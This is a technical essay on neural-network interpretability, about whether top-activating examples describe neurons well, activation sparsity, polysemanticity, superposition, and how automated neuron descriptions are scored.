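*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a procedure that ranks the neurons within each layer on each token. Of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly active (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

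If the loss started at 2, the model's typical probability for the correct next token would be $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. A 2.9% rise in the loss would lower it to 12.8%.

The 2.9% is an average over all tokens, so it could hide serious damage to a few of them. The average would be the same if the loss rose by almost three times its average value on one token in 100 and did not change on the rest. Still, removing that many activations at once is a demanding test, and Tigges and colleagues describe the effects on the model's capabilities as modest.

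### How both results can be true

Oikarinen and Weng ranked a single unit's activations across inputs, while Tigges and colleagues ranked the activations of different units on a single input. A unit's activation on one input can be weak compared with its activations on other inputs and still be stronger than any other unit's on that input.

The table shows four units and 1,000 inputs. For simplicity, suppose that each activation's effect on the output equals its size and that the effects add up.

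| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 to 250 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 251 to 255 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 256 to 500 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 501 to 505 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 506 to 750 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 751 to 755 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 756 to 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |

Nearly all of unit A's effect comes from the 245 inputs on which its activation is 4, and a list of its top five examples would include none of them. Its top five inputs account for only 4.5% of its effect, and its top 100 for 39%, much as in ResNet-50. Yet if we keep only the strongest unit on each input, we remove 75% of the activations and lose only 7% of the total effect, so by that measure the network looks sparse, as Qwen does.

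Removing 92.2% of the activations with little damage therefore doesn't show that researchers can ignore everything below a unit's top examples. To test that directly, they would have to keep each unit active only on its own top few inputs and set it to zero everywhere else. In the table, keeping only the top five inputs for each unit would remove 95.5% of the total effect.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also ranked units for given inputs, to find the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right form of a verb, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". When they left about 200 neurons active as normal and set every other neuron to its average, the model still preferred the right form almost as strongly. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two neurons. The ranking used each neuron's estimated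 effect on the choice of verb form, not activation alone, so a weakly active neuron could be included if the output was sensitive to it. The result shows that a few neurons are enough for this task, but not which of a neuron's other inputs matter.

### What counts as a strong activation?

Tigges and colleagues make another claim, closer to Top Impact, that neurons have most of their effect on later parts of the network when their activation is above the 97th percentile or, for negative activations, below the 3rd. This seems to conflict with the results for ResNet-50, where even the top 10% of images accounted for only 31% of a channel's effect.

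The two networks may simply differ. The measurements also differ, because a language-model neuron has a separate activation for each token, while Oikarinen and Weng averaged each channel over a whole image. An image with a small patch that strongly activates the channel can still have an unremarkable average. Setting channels to zero could also have inflated the effect of ordinary images, as in the example of the channel that is always at 5.

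But suppose Tigges and colleagues are right about all neurons. If a neuron processes a million tokens, its top 3% consists of 30,000 cases, and a list of the top 20 includes one in every 1,500 of them. The bottom 3% consists of another 30,000, none of which the list includes.

The cases in the top 3% are also much weaker, on the whole, than the ones on the list. If the activations followed a normal distribution, the top 3% would start at 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and half of them would be below 2.2. The 20th highest of a million would be at about 4.1. So a researcher measuring influence and one reading examples can mean very different things by "strong activations".

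The sparsity result leads to a similar number. If the model keeps 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts on an average token, then an average neuron is kept on 7.8% of the tokens that reach it, or 78,000 out of a million. Some neurons will be kept far more often than others, and the procedure doesn't check that every activation it keeps is necessary. But the result gives no reason to think that a neuron matters on only a few dozen tokens.

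### Do other language models need as few neurons?

inneratom-ai replied to Goodfire on 28 November 2026 with tests on 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, which means that they use all their neurons on every token. The tests fixed the acceptable rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

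In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token, smallest model | Neurons kept per token, largest model |
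|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 | 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 | 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 | 170,000 |

Whether larger models are easier to interpret therefore depends on the measure. Explaining everything the largest Gemma 3 model does on one token would mean accounting for 286,000 activations, even after discarding nearly four-fifths of the total. An average neuron's activation in that model would be kept on about 215,000 of every million tokens, almost three times as many as in the Goodfire result.

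Earlier work by Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, supports the trend in shares. They measured the largest share of activations they could set to zero while keeping at least 99% of a model's accuracy. For each token, they kept the activations with the largest absolute values until these values added up to a chosen fraction of the total, so the number kept could vary between tokens. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the share they could remove tended to grow with model size. It also varied considerably between tasks, so a single figure for a whole model may be misleading.

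inneratom-ai calculates that including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept in Goodfire's own model, under Goodfire's rule, from 7.8% to about 18%. This implies that the shared expert has around 500 neurons per layer, more than the 320 that Goodfire kept from all the chosen experts. But the 18% counts every neuron in the shared expert, including any that could be removed. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% of them was enough to stay within the same rise in loss. So the original figure made the model look sparser than it is, but 88% of its active neurons can still be removed on a typical token without exceeding that rise.

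The router can also affect how selective a neuron looks in its top examples. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when K-means grouped the tokens instead of the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from how the tokens were sorted before they reached the neurons. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and inneratom-ai has not run the check there.

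### Activations that look like no activation

Some responses that researchers routinely treat as inactive are important. A neuron in an MLP layer first computes a weighted sum, called its pre-activation, and then applies a function to it. Older networks replaced every negative pre-activation with zero, so only positive ones could have an effect. Most current language models use a smooth function instead, such as

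$$\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

This turns a pre-activation of $-1$ into $-0.27$ and one of $-5$ into $-0.03$. The results are small, but they differ from zero and from each other.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, tested whether these small values matter. In each layer, they picked the neurons they call most "entangled", meaning those that give widely different outputs for similar inputs. They set these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. Doing this to 2% of the neurons was enough to double the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which means the typical probability of the correct next token halved. For Qwen3 8B, it took 5%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons did much less damage.

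The damage was greatest for grammar. Kong and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only slightly and tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one. Changing the most entangled 1% of neurons caused large drops in accuracy. For comparison, they changed enough of the least entangled neurons to raise perplexity by the same amount, which took between 20% and 50% of each layer, and accuracy stayed about the same.

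One neuron in a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B, suggests how this works. Kong and colleagues looked for the pairs of similar inputs that the neuron separates most, and found mostly grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the top ten pairs, both words had negative pre-activations, one much more negative than the other. A researcher who sorted tokens by this neuron's activation and read from the top would miss this distinction.

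The two results are compatible because Kong and colleagues changed a few unusual neurons on every token, whereas Goodfire removed whichever neurons were weakest on each token. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the layer also multiplies the activation function's output by a second number, which can be large. A negative pre-activation can therefore produce a final activation strong enough for Goodfire's method to keep it. Kong and colleagues' result still shows that "inactive" needs a definition based on the network's output, and that a cut-off at zero can remove something the model relies on.

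### Where a response is most informative

Neuroscientists have a related argument about brain cells. They often describe a sensory neuron by its tuning curve, which plots the neuron's average response against a property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar on a screen. The preferred stimulus is the angle that produces the strongest response. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, warn that this term encourages people to assume the neuron mainly carries information about that stimulus.

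Suppose the average response to a stimulus $x$ is $f(x)$, and the response varies from one occasion to the next with a constant standard deviation $\sigma$. If the stimulus changes by a small amount $\delta$, the average response changes by about $f'(x)\,\delta$, where $f'(x)$ is the slope of the curve. The change is easy to detect if it is large compared with $\sigma$. Squaring the ratio and dividing by $\delta^2$ gives the Fisher information:

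$$J(x) = \frac{f'(x)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The slope is zero at the top of a smooth peak, so the response there carries no information about small changes in the input. The table gives the values for a bell-shaped curve with $\sigma = 1$, $f(x) = 10\,e^{-x^2/2}$.

| Distance from the preferred stimulus | Average response | Information about small changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 19 |
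| 1 | 6.1 | 37 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 24 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The response is most informative where it is at 61% of its maximum. If noise grows with the response, the numbers change, but the information is still zero at the peak. When several neurons have independent noise, their information adds up, as in the formula that *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding* uses for cells in macaque visual cortex. So a stimulus at one neuron's peak can be easy to identify from other neurons, because it falls on the slopes of their curves.

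Fisher information concerns only fine distinctions, though. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, instead measured how much a neuron's response to a stimulus reduces uncertainty about which of all possible stimuli was present. For a typical bell-shaped tuning curve with little noise, the neuron was most informative about stimuli 37 degrees from the preferred angle, where its response was a little under half its maximum. With four times as much noise, it was most informative about the preferred angle. Noise can easily blur the difference between two moderate responses, but a very strong response is still unlikely to come from a stimulus far from the preferred angle.

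Whether the slopes or the peak are best also depends on the task. When the task was only to distinguish two angles 6 degrees apart, the slopes were best at every noise level that Butts and Goldman tried, but for two opposite directions, the peak was best. *How Do Neurons Look at the World?* (Solla, 2006) describes this work as resolving a puzzle in which two standard measures of information had given different results for the same neuron.

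If units in a network work like this, top-activating examples are useful for coarse questions, such as whether a passage is about skiing at all. They are much less useful for learning how a unit helps to separate one moderately snowy scene from another. The activation levels at which a unit is most informative about small changes also depend on the shape of its response. The linear unit that separates category A from category B has the same slope everywhere, so with constant noise it would be equally informative about small changes at every activation level.

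It is less clear what should count as noise in a network, since the same input normally produces the same activation every time. Butts and Goldman also count variation caused by other aspects of the stimulus, which does occur in networks. For example, two photographs with equal amounts of snow may activate a unit differently because of their other contents. When such variation is large, the peak becomes more useful, as it does in the brain.

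The later parts of a network may also not use information that a unit carries. In the bell-shaped example, suppose the next layer subtracts 8 from the unit's activation and replaces negative results with zero. The unit would be most informative at an activation of about 6, but activations below 8 would not affect the output.

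## When top examples differ, does the unit represent one concept or several?

Some lists of top-activating examples have no obvious theme. The best-known is for the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image network. The original description, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, also lists cat legs. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two more cases, which Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found in the image network ResNet-50. One neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

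Researchers usually call such units polysemantic. For several years their leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so some units must represent several unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Cammarata argued that most of these units have a single function, which researchers had misidentified.

### More concepts than units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in very small networks trained on invented data. One of these networks receives a list of five features, compresses it into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list:

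$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $h$ is the pair of numbers and $x'$ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction in the plane. When the features are usually present, the network gives the two most important features directions at right angles and drops the other three. When they are rare, it stores more than two by using directions that are not all at right angles.

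Suppose the five directions are 72 degrees apart, each has a length of 1.2, and every entry of $b$ is −0.45. If one feature is present at full strength and the rest are absent, the network reconstructs it at 0.99 and sets the others to zero. But if two features that are not neighbours are present at full strength, the network outputs zero for both and 0.44 for the one between them, even though that feature is absent.

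Representing several features with one unit works better when those features rarely occur together. If each of five features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in 2.3% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more occur together in 81%.

If a model represents five features with only two units, at least one unit has to respond to three or more features, counting negative responses. That unit's top examples could easily be a mix of cats and cars.

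There are strong reasons to expect concepts to share neurons in real networks. A language model has to handle far more people, places and idioms than a layer has neurons, and nearly all of them are absent from any one passage, which makes sharing useful. A space with thousands of dimensions also contains many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so interference between two concepts can be small. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless warn that it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

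Mixed top examples alone don't establish superposition, though. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible explanation of it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemantic neurons to the freedom to describe the same space with different coordinates. Suppose a network has two units and only two concepts. Cats raise both units equally, while cars raise the first and lower the second. The first unit then responds to both cats and cars, even though the network has enough units to give each concept its own. The functions that networks apply to each neuron separately discourage this arrangement but don't rule it out.

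### What the 90% figure counts

Each neuron has a positive pole and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do a single main job, possibly with a few minor offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

Finding that 90% of poles have one main role does not mean that 90% of neurons represent one concept. A neuron that responded to ships when its activation was positive and to tax law when it was negative would have two poles with one role each. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main role in 81% of neurons, and even then the two roles could be unrelated. Counting poles is still sensible if the aim is to describe everything a neuron does.

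Cammarata says that the share of neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures also depends on how many of their weak activations one includes. The Titanic neuron activates weakly for other voyages and for technology of the period, such as steam engines, and the Trump neuron does so for MAGA hats and people connected to him. In his experience, including weaker activations mostly adds related things and seldom makes a neuron look like an arbitrary mixture. In the sets of neurons he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but he describes these samples as relatively small.

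Errors in the tools can also make a neuron seem to have more functions than it does. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

These figures differ greatly from earlier ones. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of their image units polysemantic. But the studies used different networks, tools and criteria. One study could count a "main job with offshoots" as one job, while another could count it as several concepts. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and doesn't think a single score is very important.

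Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His estimate is compatible with the 90% figure, because someone could label most neurons correctly and still not know how they work together. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

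### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something closely related as well, and then something related to that. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to also detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which makes sense as a next step from "diy" but has little in common with "iy" and does not contain it.

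The members of a category can resemble each other in this way without sharing any one feature, as in Wittgenstein's family resemblance. In *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), the linguist George Lakoff described human categories built by chaining. His best-known example, from R. M. W. Dixon's work on the Australian language Dyirbal, is a class of nouns that includes women, the sun, fire and a stinging grub. The sun is a woman in myth, fire is like the sun, and the grub's sting feels like sunburn. Someone who saw only women and grubs would be very unlikely to find the connection.

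Top-activating examples can omit the connecting cases in the same way. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to 5,000 passages with "iy" in some other word, 4,000 with "do it yourself" and 100 with "diy". About 90% of the time, its top ten examples would include no "diy". The neuron would look polysemantic because "diy", which links the other two groups, is rare in the search corpus. If the "iy" passages produced slightly higher activations than the rest, they would fill the list, and the neuron would look simpler than it is.

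Cammarata reinterprets the older image examples by finding a feature that all the inputs share. On his account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article about his essay, adds that foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels have the opposite effect. These additional examples support the V-shape explanation better than cats and cars alone, although it should also explain the cat legs in the original description.

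Cammarata also revisits a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition and thought that later neurons recovered the car feature from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He says the "dog" neurons respond to things that face the camera and are symmetrical, as dogs in photographs often are.

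Cammarata reduced a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch to test whether a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts into the same neuron. According to 高, all ten neurons were still interpretable, but they covered a wider range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This counts against the idea that any shortage leads to arbitrary mixtures. But it is a weaker test of superposition than it appears, because curves are common in photographs, and Elhage and colleagues found superposition when features were rare. When features were common, their small networks represented only the most important ones. Rare features, such as the names of minor historical figures, would make a harder test.

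Cammarata reports a similar pattern in other networks. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had, for example, one neuron for many kinds of car where larger ones had several. He could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons in an improved version with the same size and training data as the original, where he had earlier found almost none that were easy to interpret. Architecture can therefore make neurons easier or harder to interpret, so results from one network may not apply to all networks.

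### Grouping activations by cause and effect

For each strong activation, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused it and how it affected later neurons. They then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes", so they wouldn't have to judge by eye whether two passages are about the same thing. A mode can include passages on different topics, and passages containing the same word can belong to different modes.

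Dreyer and colleagues had similarly split polysemantic neurons in image networks into several "virtual" neurons each. Every virtual neuron has its own circuit, which is the part of the network that produces the original neuron's response to one concept.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have only one mode or have one that accounts for the overwhelming majority of their effect. The others have a few modes, and some are polysemantic. For example, a Colorado neuron has a rare mode for tornadoes.

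"One dominant mode" refers to effects, not to how many inputs activate the neuron. If 900 activations in one mode have an effect of 10 each, and 600 in another have an effect of 0.5 each, the second mode accounts for 40% of the activations but only 3% of the total effect. Someone studying what the neuron does for the network could reasonably ignore the second mode, but someone using the neuron to detect the first concept would get 600 false alarms unless a higher threshold excluded them.

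The number of modes also depends on how similar two activations must be to go in the same group. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons with random directions, which helps with this problem. A random direction mixes many neurons, so its activations should have more varied causes. If random directions had just as few modes, the small number would reflect the grouping method more than the neurons.

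Grouping examples by topic can give a different answer from grouping them by cause. *NeuronScope* split descriptions of one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B into short segments, which formed several well-separated clusters of meaning. It treats this as intuitive evidence that the neuron has several roles. But "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably fall into separate clusters too, and the clusters alone can't show whether the same earlier neurons are responsible for both.

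One dominant mode may be less common in dense models than in the mixture-of-experts model that Tigges and colleagues studied. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models, although Cammarata found roughly similar polysemanticity in both.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, started from the neuron's output. A neuron in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the data that later layers read:

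$$\text{contribution} = a(x)\,w$$

Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the input $x$, and $w$ is the fixed list. Inputs can change the size and sign of the contribution, but they can't give it a new direction. We can therefore ask what $w$ represents without first finding a theme in the inputs.

The "John" neuron shows how the two approaches can disagree. Its inputs look like two concepts, password crackers and Gospel authors, but its output for both is the name "John", which the automated description of its inputs omits.

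Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a problem for superposition, because if a neuron helped to represent two unrelated concepts, its one list $w$ would have to include something for both. It would then add both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one.

But the 1% is a share of cases, not neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to one kind of input. The measurement also relies on a readout that translates $w$ into words, so it could miss a second concept that the readout doesn't express. And one word can have several meanings, so a neuron that promoted "bank" after passages about rivers and about loans might seem to add one concept, even if only the spelling connected the two meanings.

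Inputs still matter for some purposes. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs to detect harmful text. These neurons generally outperformed keyword and similarity searches, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The "John" neuron might be easy to describe by its output and still be useless for detecting questions about password cracking.

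### Can a clever reader unify any list?

Cammarata argues that inputs can belong together for reasons that aren't obvious at first. Tigges and colleagues argue the same, citing the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin. In their 1985 paper *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*, Murphy and Medin argue that similarity alone doesn't make a concept coherent. In their view, people's knowledge of how the world works holds a category together. For example, we might call a man drunk because he jumped into a swimming pool fully clothed. Few people's idea of a drunk includes that behaviour, but drunkenness would explain it.

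This supports looking for a common cause in the network when the inputs look unrelated. But Murphy and Medin also caution that any two things share an unlimited number of attributes. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, can both be dropped, and neither can hear well. A shared attribute is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents one concept until somebody shows that the network uses it.

A reader can find a theme that fits unrelated images by coincidence. For the neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars, an English speaker might think of "lipstick on a pig", but the phrase is almost certainly irrelevant to a network that learned from labelled photographs. Clock faces, combination locks and tall birds might all contain a thin pointer, if the bird's neck counts as one. If a reader can think of 1,000 themes, and each has an independent 1 in 200 chance of fitting two unrelated kinds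 of image, the chance that at least one fits is more than 99%. Language-model agents, which now do much of this work, can consider many more themes than a person.

Chains are even easier to find. In 高's illustration of recursive generalization, a neuron for rapeseed flowers spreads through yellow things, round things and animals in flower fields until it reaches broccoli. But rapeseed and broccoli both belong to the cabbage family, so there is at least one other explanation. If each of 10,000 concepts is associated with 50 others at random, three steps from any concept give $50^3$ = 125,000 paths, which is usually enough to reach any other. Lakoff said of human categories that a chain can make sense of a member without predicting that it would belong, but a description of a neuron has to predict what activates it if anyone is to rely on it.

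A fair test would have researchers write down the proposed concept first and then try inputs on which it disagrees with the simple list. For the cat-and-car neuron, the two readings predict the following:

| New image | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it detects cat faces and car fronts |
|---|---|---|
| A V-shaped flame | Strong response | Weak response |
| A cat's face, edited to remove any V | Weak response | Strong response |
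| A car front with no V | Weak response | Strong response |

The foxes, flames and fireboat jets in 高's account look like successes on the first row. However, if Cammarata's team arrived at "V" by looking at those images, they can't also serve as an independent test of it. Ablating earlier neurons that detect slanted edges would help too. If those neurons drive the response, ablating them should weaken it for both cats and cars. If it weakens only for cars, the neuron probably combines two detectors.

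Researchers could test for a chain by checking copies of the model saved during training to see whether "diy" appeared after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Someone who had seen only the early copies could also try to predict the next extension from a list that included unrelated decoys.

None of this measures how readily readers find connections between unrelated examples. To measure that, researchers could combine the top examples of two randomly chosen neurons into one list, mix these spliced lists with genuine ones that contain two visible kinds of input, and ask readers who don't know which is which to find a single theme in each. If readers succeeded as often with the spliced lists, their success with the genuine ones would not be evidence that each neuron represents one concept. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure, and including spliced lists would show how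 much of that figure comes from the people or models doing the labelling.

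## How well do descriptions based on top examples predict new cases?

A reader can often find a theme that fits a list of examples by coincidence. A stricter test of a description is whether it predicts how the unit responds to text that wasn't used to write it. Researchers measure this in several ways, and a description can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### How researchers score a description

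In the oldest method, simulation, a language model predicts activations from a description, and the description is scored by how well those predictions correlate with the real activations. Bills and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Shone and Dunlap list the poor fit of Bills and colleagues' descriptions as one reason researchers moved away from single neurons. Also in 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues studied the effects of changing a neuron's activation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) write in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that Huang, Geiger and colleagues showed the existing scores were a poor guide to how well a description predicts these effects.

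Simulation can also score broad descriptions too highly, because most of the test passages activate the unit. EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for this work, gives the example of a latent that responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts. A model given a broad description could predict a response to every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation, since the test includes few passages where the word appears and the latent doesn't respond.

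Detection is easier, since it requires predicting only whether a passage activates the unit. It includes passages that don't, as does fuzzing, its counterpart for marked tokens. In generation, a model instead writes new text that fits the description, and the researcher checks whether the text activates the unit. *COSY* does this for image networks by having a text-to-image model draw the described concept and comparing the unit's activations on those pictures with its activations on a control set.

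Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 in its cheapest form and $18,700 if the model predicts one token at a time.

They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions matched the passages that activate the latents. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But in tests by van der Ben and colleagues, rewording the descriptions changed fuzzing scores substantially, while simulation and detection scores barely changed. On a scale where 1 means that rewording makes no difference, the stability of fuzzing scores was only 0.24 for one model and 0.27 for the other. This supports the recommendation by Paulo and colleagues to use more than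 one method.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall put numbers on Bricken and colleagues' distinction between latents that are specific to a context and latents that are sensitive to it:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{activating texts that contain the concept}}{\text{all activating texts}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{activating texts that contain the concept}}{\text{all texts that contain the concept}}$$

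In the earlier example, a unit responds to 1,000 passages of kind A and 20,000 of kind B. If its description is "kind A", recall is 100%, because every A passage activates the unit, but precision is less than 5%. (Some papers treat the description as a prediction of the unit and swap the two names. Oikarinen and colleagues, for instance, use "recall" for what is precision here.)

Asking people whether the top examples match a description measures precision only at the top of the activation range. Generation, which tests whether new texts written from the description activate the unit, measures only recall. A description can therefore do well on both tests even if it doesn't fit many of the texts that activate the unit more weakly. Detection, which tests how well someone can use the description to pick out the texts that activate the unit, can reveal both low precision and low recall, but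 only if the test includes activating texts from the whole range and texts that match the description but don't activate the unit.

### What 95% accuracy means

Tigges and colleagues used all three approaches to test descriptions that research agents had written for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the detection test, a judge model given the description distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

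For simulation, Tigges and colleagues measured how well predicted activations could make up for ablating the neuron. The predictions undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If ablation raised the model's loss by 0.010, and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of that, the predictions would undo about 0.006. This measure is more demanding than a correlation because it weights errors by how much they affect the model's loss. However, the result applies to the neuron's strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues say people can describe most precisely.

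In the generation test, models wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons. But a description that covers only an exaggerated case of a concept could pass this test as easily as one that covers the whole concept.

The 95% figure is easy to misread because most texts don't activate a given unit. Suppose a detection test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, and the judge misclassifies 5% of each. If the judge then used the same description on a million ordinary texts, of which 1,000 activate the unit, it would correctly select 950 of those but also 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950 texts. Only 950 of the 50,900 selected texts, or about 2%, would activate the unit.

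| Share of texts that activate the unit | Share of selected texts that activate it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 3 in 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

The bottom row is realistic for many sparse autoencoder latents. Paulo and colleagues say that each of these latents activates on less than 0.01% of the relevant passages. For neurons, the row that applies depends on what counts as activating. If only the top 3% of cases count, it is the second row.

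These figures also depend on how many of the errors are missed cases and how many are false positives. A judge that accepts 90.1% of activating texts and 0.1% of the others has the same 95% accuracy on a balanced test. If a unit responds to 1 text in 1,000, 47% of the texts this judge selects would be real cases. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this judge from one whose selections are right 2% of the time, so researchers should report the two error rates separately.

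Measuring a low false-alarm rate also requires many non-activating texts. If a judge raises no false alarms on 100 of them, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. If about one text in 1,000 is a real case, a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate that caught every real case would still select about 30 wrong texts for each right one.

Adding more random texts doesn't solve every problem, because most are far from the boundary of the concept. Suppose a unit responds to coffee but its description is "hot drinks", and that coffee appears in 1 text in 1,000 and other hot drinks in another 1 in 1,000. In a test with 50 random non-activating texts, there is about a 5% chance that any of them mentions tea, cocoa or another hot drink. The description would usually get a perfect score, yet half the texts that fit it would not activate the unit.

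### Latents described as "coffee"

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked for errors of this kind by hand. They used publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, and found more than 150 latents whose automatic descriptions mention coffee.

Some descriptions were accurate. One latent described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four sets of sentences, from ones about quantum physics to ones about a man sipping a cappuccino. But it did not respond to "ristretto", "portafilter" or "crema".

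Other descriptions did much worse. A latent described as "words related to coffee" responded to only two of the coffee terms tested, "frappuccino" and "arabica". Only five of the coffee latents responded to "macchiato". These are failures of recall. If the first latent's top examples were mostly about frappuccinos and arabica beans, "words related to coffee" would be a natural guess. Top examples can therefore lead to descriptions that are too broad as well as too narrow.

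Some descriptions also failed on precision. A latent described as "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". A better description would be "words that begin with coff". The latent may therefore be quite consistent, and the error lies in calling it a concept. Another latent, whose description mentions wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own.

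Coffins are much rarer than coffee in ordinary text, so a detection test with randomly chosen passages would probably give "references to coffee" a high score. To find the mistake, someone has to think of including passages about coffins.

The descriptions also didn't reliably distinguish similar latents. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee-related latents from one layer and chose ten terms to fit each description, such as "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee. After they adjusted for differences in scale, only two of the five sets of terms activated the intended latent most strongly.

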